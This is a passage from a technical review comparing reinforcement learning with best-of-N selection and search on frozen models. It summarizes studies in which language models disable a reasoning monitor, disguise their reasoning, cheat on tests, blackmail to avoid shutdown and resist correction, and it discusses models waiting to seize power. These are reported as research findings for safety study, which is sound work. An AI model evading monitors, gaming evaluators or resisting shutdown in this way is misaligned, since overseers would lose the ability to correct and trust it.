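Heath also tested an overseer that learns its judgments from examples. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely an action in Camera Dropbox was to belong to the intended behavior and to the hack, and the difference between the estimates served as the approval. The best version produced no hacking but produced the intended behavior only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval.

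This doesn't show that learned approval is safe. Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, while the original experiments used about a million, and most results come from a single run. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to hack. Longer training might make it competent or bring the hack back. MONA is attractive mainly because it doesn't require anyone to be able to recognize the hack, but these classifiers learned from examples of it, so somebody had to be able to recognize it.

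### Keeping the performance and the off switch

Rubi Hudson, who wrote *The Case for Predictive Models*, has since proposed a different use of myopic training in *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026), a paper at the machine learning conference ICML. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid shutdown or changes to the goal. Earlier ways of making agents corrigible either worked only for particular goals or greatly reduced performance. Hudson's method modifies nearly any goal to make the agent corrigible, without reducing performance until somebody requests a change.

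Let Q(s, a) be the total future reward an agent can expect after taking action a in state s. Rewarding each action immediately with its Q-value makes the agent myopic while leaving its best actions the same. But if disabling the off switch was a good action before, it still has a high Q-value. Hudson therefore adds two steps. The agent gets a free option to refuse any shutdown or update, which makes it wasteful to spend effort preventing one. The new reward is then

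Q(s, a, refuse) + δ if the agent accepts

where δ is a small bonus. The agent earns what the action would have been worth had it refused, and a little more for not refusing.

In Hudson's example, an agent has to cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown, and it can take a detour to press a button that disables the tile. Suppose the direct route is worth 10, the detour is worth 8, and the tile triggers a shutdown half the time.

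| Action | Value under the original goal | Value under the new goal (δ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Direct route, accept shutdown | 5 | 11 |
| Press button, refuse shutdown | 8 | 8 |
| Press button, accept shutdown | 8 | 9 |

Refusing scores best under the original goal. If developers simply forbid refusal, the agent presses the button, because 8 is more than 5. Under the new goal, it accepts directly.

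Hudson's gridworld experiments support this. The agents with the new goal accepted shutdown in about 90% of runs, which is close to the maximum because the tile sent a signal only 90% of the time. Agents under four other training schemes accepted it in fewer than 10% of runs. In most runs, those that could not refuse learned to press the button instead. In a second gridworld, where agents picked fruit, giving them a large reward for accepting updates worked almost as well as the transformation when fruit was plentiful.

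Hudson also tested the idea on three language models, using programming tasks that a model can pass only by exploiting the tests. The prompt warned that a monitor would read the model's reasoning and shut it down if it planned to cheat. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73.4% of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal, the rate fell to 1.0%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17.3% to 0.1%. This shows that models can follow a description of such a goal. Hudson leaves the question of whether training would instill the goal to later work.

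The models with the transformed goal still cheated on 92.2% of the tasks. Hudson's method isn't meant to prevent reward hacking, which is its main difference from MONA. MONA relies on an overseer's foresight and gives up plans whose value the overseer can't see, whereas Hudson's method relies on the agent's own prediction of future reward. It therefore keeps those plans, including harmful ones that people must stop in time. The theorem also assumes that the original goal places no value on its own survival and that disabling the off switch leaves the agent at least slightly worse off.

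### Can training shape a model's character?

Both methods change what training rewards, but neither guarantees which values a model will develop. Developers also try to shape a model's character directly, with mixed results.

In 2025, Anthropic found that models from several companies sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would prevent this in Anthropic's Claude models. Examples of good behavior worked much better when they included the ethical reasoning behind it. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on responses without the reasoning reduced the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, and adding the reasoning to the same responses reduced it to 3%.

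Some of the training carried over to very different situations. In one dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice. Clauday reports that 3 million tokens of this data had as much effect as 85 million tokens of scenarios that imitated the test. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about AIs that behave well. Misbehavior fell by more than a factor of three, although none of this material resembled the test. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, which matters for the view that developers can keep training on results if they are careful about the model's character.

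Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team was less encouraging. He wrote in the team's December 2026 *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that training on close copies of a test improved the score on that test without improving separate audits. Developers can apparently make good behavior spread further by teaching the reasons for it, but they can't yet predict how far. Good scores also can't rule out the kind of model Shlegeris describes, which waits for a chance to seize power, because it would behave well on any test it recognized.

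## Whether the same selection is safer outside the weights than inside

A developer who has a selector can use its scores for reinforcement learning or for best-of-N with a frozen model. The two methods can be compared fairly only at equal selection pressure, because almost any method does harm when it optimizes hard enough against a faulty selector. Researchers usually measure this pressure as the KL divergence from the original model.

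At equal optimization pressure, ideal versions of best-of-N sampling and training give nearly the same results on average. Best-of-N has one firm advantage, a cap on how often it returns rare outputs. Real training can also depart from its ideal in ways that sampling from a frozen model can't, though researchers disagree about how much this matters.

### Two limits on best-of-N

The KL divergence of best-of-N follows from a short calculation. Give each output a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's outputs that the selector scores lower. If there are no ties and every single output is improbable, one draw is equally likely to have any rank. The best of N draws ranks below u only when all N draws do, which happens with probability u^N, so its density at u is N × u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density over the selected outputs. For the best of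 N draws, ln u averages −1/N, which gives

KL = ln N + (N − 1) × (−1/N) = ln N − (N − 1)/N

This comes to 1.8 nats for N = 16, 5.9 for N = 1,000 and 12.8 for a million.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. The bound is close when the model rarely repeats an output among the N draws, and much too high when repeats are common. If a model can only answer 0 or 1, with equal probability, best-of-N can never move its output distribution more than ln 2 (about 0.7) nats from the original, but the formula grows without limit as N increases.

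The other limit is the cap on rare outputs. Let p be the probability that a single draw is of some type, such as a program with a hidden back door. Best-of-N can return one only if at least one of the N draws is one, so

probability of returning one ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^N ≤ Np

With N = 16 and p of one in a billion, the probability is at most 16 in a billion, whatever the selector.

A limit on KL divergence alone is much weaker. KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small even if a model makes a few rare outputs enormously more likely. A trained model 1.8 nats from the original, the same distance as best-of-16, could produce an output about 10% of the time that the original produces once in a billion samples. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the KL formula to Rényi divergences, some of which are stricter. The strictest is the logarithm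 of the largest factor by which any output has become more likely. For best-of-N it is at most ln N, which is equivalent to the cap that no output becomes more than N times as likely.

Whether training would use that freedom depends on the reward. LawrenceC gave an example in a comment on Buck Shlegeris's post on RLHF. Suppose a model can write a million ordinary sentences, with rewards spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one adversarial sentence that gets a reward of 100,000 because of an error in the selector. If all the sentences are equally likely, the best of 100 draws will be the adversarial sentence about one time in 10,000, and the rest of the time its reward will average about 99.

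Ideal training with a KL penalty multiplies each sentence's probability by exp(reward/β), where β is the penalty's strength. At a β of about 7,200, the adversarial sentence makes up half the output, while the ordinary sentences have improved by only about 0.1 points. A stronger penalty keeps the adversarial sentence rare but leaves the model almost unchanged. LawrenceC concluded that setting the penalty correctly in such a case would be very hard, if not impossible, unless developers first cut off extreme rewards.

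In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if errors in the reward are light-tailed, meaning that large ones become rare quickly enough, weakening the KL penalty lets the optimal policy reach arbitrarily high true quality. If the errors are heavy-tailed, so that huge ones are less rare, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while doing no better than the original model. The reward models they measured appeared light-tailed, but they warn that future sources of reward may not be, since many real-world quantities are heavy-tailed.

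The cap on best-of-N helps only if bad outputs are rare to begin with:

| Share of bad outputs in the model (p) | Most that best-of-16 can return | Most that best-of-1,000 can return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 16 in a billion | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | Over 99.9% |

Programs that store the expected test answers are common enough to belong near the bottom of the table, where the cap gives almost no protection. Even in the top row, a billion requests could produce 16 bad outputs, compared with about one from the original model. The cap also applies only to one round of selection from a fixed model, not to repeated rounds of training on the selected outputs.

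### Does training separate looking good from being good?

The objection davidad raised against Shlegeris concerns systematic mistakes by human raters rather than rare outputs. One such mistake is preferring an impressive fabrication to "I don't know". Ordinary text that sounds well reasoned also tends to be coherent and consistent with other sources, and a predictor reproduces that correlation. Reinforcement learning breaks the correlation by reinforcing whatever raters respond to. Filtering selects among outputs that still have it, so it also tends to select for the underlying quality.

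Shlegeris agreed about the raters and the predictor but was unsure about the rest, because ideal training with a KL penalty also only reweights the model's existing outputs. Shlegeris added that which method does worse at a given score depends on how the score relates to true quality.

Erik Jenner, another commenter, suggested a toy example that makes the disagreement precise. An output has a measured score X and a true quality Y, which both follow the standard normal distribution (average 0, standard deviation 1) and have a correlation of 0.5. If the output with the highest X is picked from 1,000, its X is 3.24 on average. Y rises by half a point on average for each point of X, so the picked output's Y is 1.62 on average.

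Training could instead change the distribution so that a typical output scores 3.24. If it raises only the average of X, then Y stays at 0, and all the apparent improvement is false. It could also raise both averages in proportion, by 3.24 and 1.62. For a shift of a in X and b in Y, with correlation ρ, the KL divergence is

(a² − 2ρab + b²) / (2(1 − ρ²))

which gives these costs:

| Method | Average score X | Average quality Y | KL divergence (nats) |
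|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 by X | 3.24 | 1.62 | 5.9 |
| Raise X alone | 3.24 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Raise X and Y in proportion | 3.24 | 1.62 | 5.25 |

Raising X alone requires more KL divergence because outputs with a very high score and only average quality are rare in the original model. An ideal KL penalty therefore favors keeping the correlation, and training with it reaches the same quality as best-of-1,000 with slightly less KL divergence. The dispute is then about how far real training departs from that ideal.

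Sam Marks described one way it might in an example worked out with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas. A model blends three components. One aims at outputs that are both true and persuasive, one at truth alone, and one at persuasion alone. Training rewards persuasiveness and can change only the weights of the blend, which must add up to 1.

Suppose the weights start out equal, the components aiming at truth average 1, and the one aiming only at persuasion averages 2, all with a standard deviation of 1. The model then averages 0.67 on truth and 1 on persuasiveness. Training for persuasiveness moves all the weight to the component aiming only at persuasion, which raises persuasiveness to 2 and lowers truth to 0. About one in 60 of the original model's outputs scores at least 2 on persuasiveness, and those that score 2 average 1.17 on truth, so filtering for persuasiveness raises truth as well.

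Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, replied that the result arises because the model can't represent the distribution that filtering would give, whatever its weights, and that with a KL penalty only such a limit can cause a mismatch. Without a penalty, he said, the outcome depends on the details of training, though the two methods seemed quite similar in practice. Marks answered that real networks may well have this limit, but didn't put much weight on the example. The example also can't explain why best-of-N gives worse results when N is too large.

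Jenner was suspicious of training because it changes the mechanisms that produce outputs. If a model has partly separate mechanisms for telling the truth and for earning high ratings, training could strengthen only the second, whereas filtering has no comparable effect. Jenner became much less sure of this after considering the Bayesian account of KL penalties.

Rohin Shah pointed out that filtering can reach a high score only by drawing more and more extreme outputs, whereas training can change how the model gets its results. For example, training might teach a model a better way to check its answers, so that good scores no longer depend on lucky draws. Shah therefore expected filtering to degrade more than training when high scores stop indicating quality at the extremes.

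The two methods also rarely apply equal optimization pressure in practice. LawrenceC noted that reinforcement learning regularly finds sentences that are 30 nats or more from what the original model would write. Matching that by sampling would take about e^30, or ten trillion, draws, and LawrenceC didn't consider the best of that many outputs clearly safe either. Jenner suspected that filtering seems safer partly because nobody filters hard enough to satisfy raters as well as a fine-tuned model does. If so, best-of-N is safer partly because it takes so much computation, and more efficient sampling would reduce that advantage.

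### How nearly the two ideals coincide

Later theory supports Shlegeris's claim about ideal training. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) proves that best-of-N gives essentially the policy RLHF would learn from a transformed reward. The transformation changes the size of the rewards but keeps their order.

Ideal RLHF is equivalent to best-of-N if the reward is ln u and β is 1/(N − 1). The best-of-N density, N × u^(N−1), equals N × exp((N − 1) × ln u), which then has the form exp(reward/β). The cap on rare outputs therefore still applies. This reward depends only on an output's rank. LawrenceC's adversarial sentence would still rank first, but its reward would be barely higher than that of the next-best sentence.

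Gui and colleagues also proved that best-of-N gets essentially the highest possible win rate for its KL divergence. The win rate is how often a judge prefers the selected output to an ordinary one. When the judge and the selector agree, best-of-16 has a win rate of 16/17, or 94.12%, and no method with the same KL divergence could exceed 94.13%.

Under strong assumptions, *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) gives a similar approximation for the untransformed reward, in which best-of-N resembles RLHF with a KL penalty that weakens slowly as N grows. For scores with a standard deviation of 1, the equivalent β is about 0.32 at N = 1,000 and 0.21 at N = 1,000,000, so drawing a thousand times more samples has about the same effect as cutting the penalty by a third.

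These results describe the policy that training is meant to produce, which actual training may not reach. Beirami and colleagues cite several experiments in which best-of-N had a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence than reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Evidently, some of the KL divergence in actual training comes from changes that don't improve the output.

### Over-optimizing a reward model

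A reward model is a network trained on human judgments to score outputs, and both methods often use one as the selector. Over-optimization happens when more selection by the reward model makes the outputs' true quality worse.

Gao and colleagues made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). To have a true score they could compute for any output, they used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained proxy reward models on its labels. The gold score at first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then leveled off or fell as the divergence grew further.

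Reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the gold score and to over-optimize. At the same proxy score, however, the two methods had similar gold scores. Shlegeris cited this finding in the exchange with davidad, but doubted that it would change either side's view of the long term. The finding is evidence against a large difference between the methods, at least for the systems of 2022. davidad replied that the gold model stands in for a human's quick verdict, whereas his real worry was the gap between such verdicts and what people would conclude with unlimited time and help.

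Another result fits poorly with Shlegeris's argument. A KL penalty let the trained model reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. In theory, the penalty should help keep the two scores linked, but in this experiment it apparently did not.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much selection a reward model can support. Their answer depends on M, the number of comparisons in its training data. If K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the gain in true quality is roughly proportional to

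√(the smaller of ln M and K)

More selection therefore stops helping once K passes about ln M. In the theoretical model, no method of using the comparisons can beat this limit, because the comparisons contain too little information to identify better outputs. The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion weights, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula closely fitted the results for both best-of-N and policy tilting, the reweighting that ideal training with a KL penalty would produce.

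The KL divergence of best-of-N grows with ln N, so the number of samples a developer can usefully draw rises roughly in proportion to the number of preference comparisons. Reinforcement learning faces the same limit on KL divergence but can exceed it without anyone increasing the number of samples.

### When more samples make the answer worse

Experiments show over-optimization at sample sizes that developers can easily run. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, answer each test question up to 512 times and used a reward model to pick one of the answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 samples. On the hard reasoning tasks of BigBench-Hard, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

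Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the GSM8K experiment in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, using three language models and up to 512 answers to each of 1,319 problems. As the number of answers per problem increased, the average score of the selected answer kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell, so a developer who looked only at the selector's scores would miss the decline.

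One proposed method chooses the number of samples, N, from a record of real outcomes, such as whether users accepted past answers. For each N, it estimates the improvement over the original model and subtracts a margin for uncertainty. It then picks the N with the largest remaining improvement, or returns to a single sample if no improvement remains. Given enough data, this guards against a harmful choice of N with high probability, but it requires observable outcomes and would not reveal a flaw that nobody notices in them.

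A separate safety filter doesn't remove the problem. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, studied a common pipeline that draws N outputs, discards those a learned safety model rejects, and returns the remaining output with the highest reward. The filter sometimes lets an unsafe output through. If the reward model scores such outputs above every safe one, the pipeline returns an unsafe output whenever at least one of the N passes the filter.

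If 1% of the model's outputs are unsafe, pass the filter and outrank all the safe ones, the pipeline returns an unsafe output 63% of the time at N = 100 and 99% at N = 500. This can happen even when the filter and the reward model are very accurate on average, because they err on so few outputs. In this worst case the probability equals the upper bound 1 − (1 − p)^N, so no tighter bound holds for every selector. In experiments with language models, the chance that an unsafe output outranked every safe candidate grew with N, and this caused most of the increase in unsafe results.

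### Pessimistic selection

The best-of-N rule picks the candidate with the highest score, without allowing for errors in the scores. With many candidates, the highest score often belongs to an output whose quality the selector has badly overestimated. Pessimistic selection lowers the score of any candidate that the selector may not be able to evaluate accurately.

Yu and colleagues call their version caution. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers from the language model. The prediction is good for familiar kinds of answer and poor for strange ones, so the size of its error indicates how far to trust the score. The selector then picks the answer with the highest value of

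reward − λ × prediction error

where λ sets the strength of the caution. They trained the small network only on GSM8K problems and tested it on other tasks as well. Each cell gives the peak accuracy and then the accuracy at 512 samples:

| Selector | GSM8K | MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model with caution | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
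| Caution alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

Caution prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and reduced it elsewhere. But on the two unfamiliar tests, the best selector ignored the reward and chose the most typical answer. Using the reward model made selection worse on those tests, and the combined rule removed only part of that harm. Choosing typical answers also gives up the unusual and excellent ones, which are a main reason to draw many samples.

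Other methods limit the selection itself. Soft best-of-N picks a candidate at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely, so one overestimated score can't decide the result alone. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a test with 75 candidates on models that control robots. With under-responsive dynamics, soft selection raised the rate of safe task completion from 48.7% to 53.0% and lowered safety violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. The gains were similar with over-responsive dynamics, but no single setting was best for both measures in every case.

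Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, proved that ordinary best-of-N achieves the best possible win rate if the developer chooses N well, but over-optimizes if N is too large. Ordinary best-of-N can make an output up to N times as likely as it was in the original model. Their remedy penalizes selection for making outputs more than M times as likely, where the developer sets M separately from N. The developer can then draw more candidates without allowing more amplification, and Sriraman and Block proved that performance doesn't decline as N grows.

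Wachi and colleagues show that such limits don't correct the filter's mistakes. They use "contamination" for the share of unsafe outputs among those that pass the filter, and "amplification" for the increase caused by later selection. If contamination is 1%, a moderate limit on how far selection may concentrate on a few outputs (a chi-squared divergence of 1) keeps the probability of an unsafe result below about 11% for any N. No such limit can guarantee a probability below the original 1%, because the selector can't distinguish safe from unsafe outputs among those the filter accepted. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise says that reducing optimization pressure during training doesn't fix an unreliable reward.

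### What each method needs from its selector

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. If a selector ranks every pair of outputs correctly, the highest-scoring candidate is also the best one, so no other selector can do better. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved this and showed that the result does not hold for reinforcement learning, which also depends on the gaps between scores.

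Suppose a model gives the right answer 10% of the time, and a selector scores every right answer 0.51 and every wrong one 0.50. Best-of-16 returns a right answer 81% of the time, the same as it would if the scores were 1 and 0. In reinforcement learning, the push toward right answers is proportional to the gap between the two scores, so it is a hundred times weaker than it would be with 1 and 0.

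A developer could fix this example by rescaling the scores, but rescaling doesn't always help. A reward model may spread its scores widely over outputs that the language model almost never writes and give the likely ones nearly equal scores. Razin and colleagues measure the spread over likely outputs as the reward variance. They proved a lower bound on the training time needed for a given improvement. The bound is proportional to the inverse cube root of the variance, so it becomes ten times longer when the variance is a thousand times smaller.

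They tested this by training a language model with 2.8 billion weights on several reward models, with all rewards put on the same scale. One reward model ranked every pair correctly, but its rewards had a variance of only 0.11. It improved the language model's true score much more slowly than less accurate reward models did, including one that ranked 66% of pairs of the language model's own outputs correctly but had a variance of 0.63. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on a learned reward model even worked better than training directly on the true reward. With longer training, the gains from learned reward models leveled off sooner, and the true score could fall because of reward hacking.

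This gives developers who use reinforcement learning a reason to prefer a reward that separates outputs sharply over one that ranks them more accurately. The reason is stronger when the training budget is limited, and the harm from less accurate ranking may appear only later. Developers who use best-of-N don't face this trade-off and can concentrate on accuracy. But the guarantee requires the selector to rank every candidate correctly, including the rare ones at the very top, and high average accuracy on typical pairs is weak evidence that it ranks those correctly.

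## How much a frozen model with external search can do

A developer who keeps optimization out of the weights may get worse results than one who trains on outcomes. Researchers have measured this difference most directly on open problems in mathematics and programming, where a program can score any proposed solution. On these problems, a frozen model that draws independent samples often scores well below a trained one. It scores much higher when it builds on its earlier attempts, and in some recent comparisons this approach has matched or beaten training.

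### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses frozen language models to improve programs over many rounds. It extends FunSearch, an earlier system that alternated between writing programs and testing them. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, compare the process to natural selection, with the language model supplying the variation. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the steps:

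1. A person writes instructions, a simple starting program, and an evaluator, which is a program that scores candidates.
2. The system takes earlier programs from its database and puts them in a prompt.
3. The language model writes changes to the code.
4. The evaluator runs the changed programs and scores them.
5. The system adds the best correct programs to the database and returns to step 2.

The database also preserves variety, so that one early success doesn't crowd out everything else. For example, it can keep several separate populations of programs.

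*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues, 2026) applies an open-source version called OpenEvolve to the problem of fitting as many ones as possible into a grid of zeros and ones, without any three rows and three columns having ones at all nine of their intersections. The language model writes programs that each build two grids. If the first grid is valid, its score is the number of ones it contains, doubled if that number equals the best so far and quadrupled if it is higher. The second grid may break the rule, and gets a little credit if it comes close to satisfying it.

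This search established the exact maximum for three grid sizes, including 116 ones for an 11-by-21 grid, and found lower bounds for 41 others. Searching each size cost about $15 to $30. It matched only four of the seven maximums mathematicians already knew, so it can miss the best solution.

Two of the programs that reached a maximum did little more than print a stored grid. A stored grid is still a real solution here, because the evaluator checks every condition the answer has to meet. But writing a good evaluator can take a long time. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and scores would guide it toward valid solutions.

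Returning the best programs to the prompt makes this search far more powerful than best-of-N. Suppose a good program needs ten improvements, and the model has a 1 in 100 chance of finding each. If it has to find all ten in a single attempt, it succeeds about once in 10²⁰ attempts. If the system keeps each improvement before looking for the next, it needs about 1,000 attempts. The loop as a whole can therefore gradually reach programs that the model would almost never write from scratch, so the cap that best-of-N puts on rare outputs doesn't apply to it.

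*AdaEvolve* (Cemri, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such loops add to a strong model. On 172 open-ended computer science problems, GPT-5 averaged 20.6 points with a single call. With 50 calls per problem, OpenEvolve raised the average to 50.8, and the paper's own system, also called AdaEvolve, raised it to 61.3. AdaEvolve shifts effort toward the populations that are improving and asks a language model for new approaches when progress stops. The open-source system in *CodeEvolve* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

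### Training the model during the search

In AlphaEvolve, the results of earlier attempts change the prompts but not the model. TTT-Discover, from *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026), also trains the model on the problem being solved. At each of 50 steps, it chooses eight earlier solutions as starting points and has the model make 64 attempts from each. It scores the attempts and updates the weights by reinforcement learning.

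Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, but a discovery needs only one excellent solution. TTT-Discover therefore maximizes

log of the average of exp(β × reward)

where a larger β puts more emphasis on the best attempts. Suppose three attempts earn rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Ordinary training that compares each reward with the average would discourage the first, leave the second alone and encourage the third, with strengths of −1, 0 and +1. With β = 2, the strengths become −0.95, −0.65 and +1.60, so training now discourages the middling attempt as well. TTT-Discover also applies a KL penalty.

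The result is a single solution, and the trained model has no further use. A developer could delete its weights after each problem, which would stop any unwanted goal from carrying over to later work.

*ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) had already combined evolutionary search with reinforcement learning, using a model with 8 billion weights. Search that also trained the model beat search with a frozen model on two models and four problems. The trained models also made faster progress on problems they had not been trained on, so they had learned something about improving programs in general.

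Three mathematical problems allow a closer comparison. In Erdős' minimum overlap problem, the goal is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups so that no single difference between a member of one and a member of the other occurs too often. In AC1 and AC2, the goal is to find a function whose convolution with itself is as flat as possible, with flatness measured differently in each. In *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) reran TTT-Discover's search with the training switched off, and again with a written memory in place of training.

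| Method | Model | Weights during search | Erdős (lower is better) | AC1 (lower is better) | AC2 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human result | – | – | 0.380927 | 1.50973 | 0.9015 |
| AlphaEvolve, second version | Gemini 2.0 | Frozen | 0.380924 | 1.50317 | 0.9610 |
| Best of 25,600 | gpt-oss-120b | Frozen | 0.380906 | 1.51004 | 0.9344 |
| OpenEvolve | gpt-oss-120b | Frozen | 0.380965 | 1.50719 | 0.9449 |
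| TTT-Discover's search without training | gpt-oss-120b | Frozen | 0.380945 | 1.50597 | 0.9537 |
| TTT-Discover's search with written memory | gpt-oss-120b | Frozen | 0.380862 | 1.50275 | 0.9608 |
| TTT-Discover | gpt-oss-120b | Trained | 0.380876 | 1.50287 | 0.9591 |
| TTT-Discover | Qwen3-8B | Trained | 0.380932 | 1.50525 | 0.9472 |
| ThetaEvolve | 8-billion-weight model | Trained | – | 1.50681 | 0.9468 |

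With gpt-oss-120b, TTT-Discover clearly beat the best of 25,600 independent samples on all three problems. But that comparison changes two things at once, because the trained model also started from earlier solutions. On AC1, reusing solutions without any training accounts for more than half of the improvement over best-of-25,600, and on AC2 for more than three quarters. On Erdős' problem, by contrast, independent samples did better than either frozen search that reused solutions without a written memory, and even beat AlphaEvolve. (OpenEvolve was at a disadvantage throughout, because its prompts grew so long that many answers hit the length limit.)

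These differences are tiny, but they matter to mathematicians because each better bound is a new result. Some problems leave no room for a difference. For example, AlphaEvolve's second version, ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover all scored 2.635983 on a standard problem of packing 26 circles into a square.

Training made a much larger difference on a GPU kernel, a low-level program that performs one operation used in predicting protein structures. The best of 25,600 kernels from frozen gpt-oss-120b took 5,390 microseconds on an H100 chip. The trained version wrote one that took 1,161, and the best human entry took 1,371. A stronger frozen system can match the trained model. *Evolving in Thought Space* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports new measurements of such kernels on its own setup, with 1,262 microseconds for TTT-Discover's kernel and 1,131 for one from K-Search, which uses frozen GPT-5.2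 and Gemini 3 Pro.

### Written memory in place of training

Liu and colleagues' system learns during the search by writing notes. Every few steps, the frozen model reads the recent results and updates two collections of text. One holds practical guidelines, such as how to avoid a common error, and the other holds strategies that raised a program's score, with examples of how earlier programs used them. All new attempts receive the guidelines, and half also receive a specific instruction, usually adapted from one of the strategies.

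With this memory, frozen models scored higher than the published results for trained models in all nine comparisons, across five problems and three models. With Qwen3-8B, this approach used 83–85% less computation than training and took about half the time, including the work of maintaining the memory. Combining memory with training gave worse results than memory alone on both problems where Liu and colleagues tried it.

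The evidence is still limited. Liu and colleagues took the trained scores from the original papers instead of repeating the training, and for ThetaEvolve's search they ran only one random seed per problem. One lucky run can decide a comparison of best scores. Their search with a frozen model and no memory also scored slightly higher than training in two of the nine comparisons, so small differences between methods mean little.

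A frozen model's lower compute use also affects the earlier comparisons. Yuksekgonul and colleagues gave the frozen and trained models the same number of samples, but each sample takes more compute when the system also trains on it. With equal compute, a frozen model could generate several times as many samples.

Written memory helps with safety because people can read what the system has learned. If a program raised its score by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator, the system would probably record the trick in memory as a successful strategy, and later programs would copy it. A reader could find the trick there if the model had described it accurately. It would be much harder to find if it were stored in the weights.

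Longer training doesn't always help either. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) tested code tasks with frequent, graded rewards and found that the model performed best after one or two training steps on a problem, then got worse. Its experiments used 320 attempts and a standard training method, while TTT-Discover used 25,600 attempts and a special objective. The paper attributes the different results mainly to how often the task gives informative rewards.

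### How many samples can replace training

Another way to measure how much a model loses without reinforcement learning is to count the independent samples it needs to equal a trained one. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) found that the two were level at 100 to 1,000 samples in mathematics. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2025) estimated that it would take 1 million to 100 million samples for programs that draw pictures.

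Chen and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights to write drawing code from a description. They compared versions from different points in training by each version's best score among N drawings. The advantage of the later versions shrank as N grew, and fitting straight lines to this trend gave an estimate of the N at which it would vanish. That estimate depends on the trend continuing far beyond the tested range. In addition, the baseline had already received 30 steps of reinforcement learning, so the comparison was not with the original model.

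The selector was a network that scores how well a picture matches its description, and training had used the same kind of score as its reward. The estimate is therefore the number of samples needed to match the trained model's score. Fewer samples might be enough to match the real quality of its drawings if training had partly taught the model to raise its score without drawing better.

The simplest reason for the wide range is that good outputs are much rarer in some tasks than in others. Suppose a trained model succeeds 60% of the time on its first attempt. The second column below gives the number of samples a frozen model needs for a 60% chance of at least one success. The last column gives the share of accepted answers that are right, assuming a selector that accepts every right answer and one in 1,000 wrong answers.

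| Frozen model's success rate | Samples needed | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 92 | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 9,200 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 920,000 | 0.1% |

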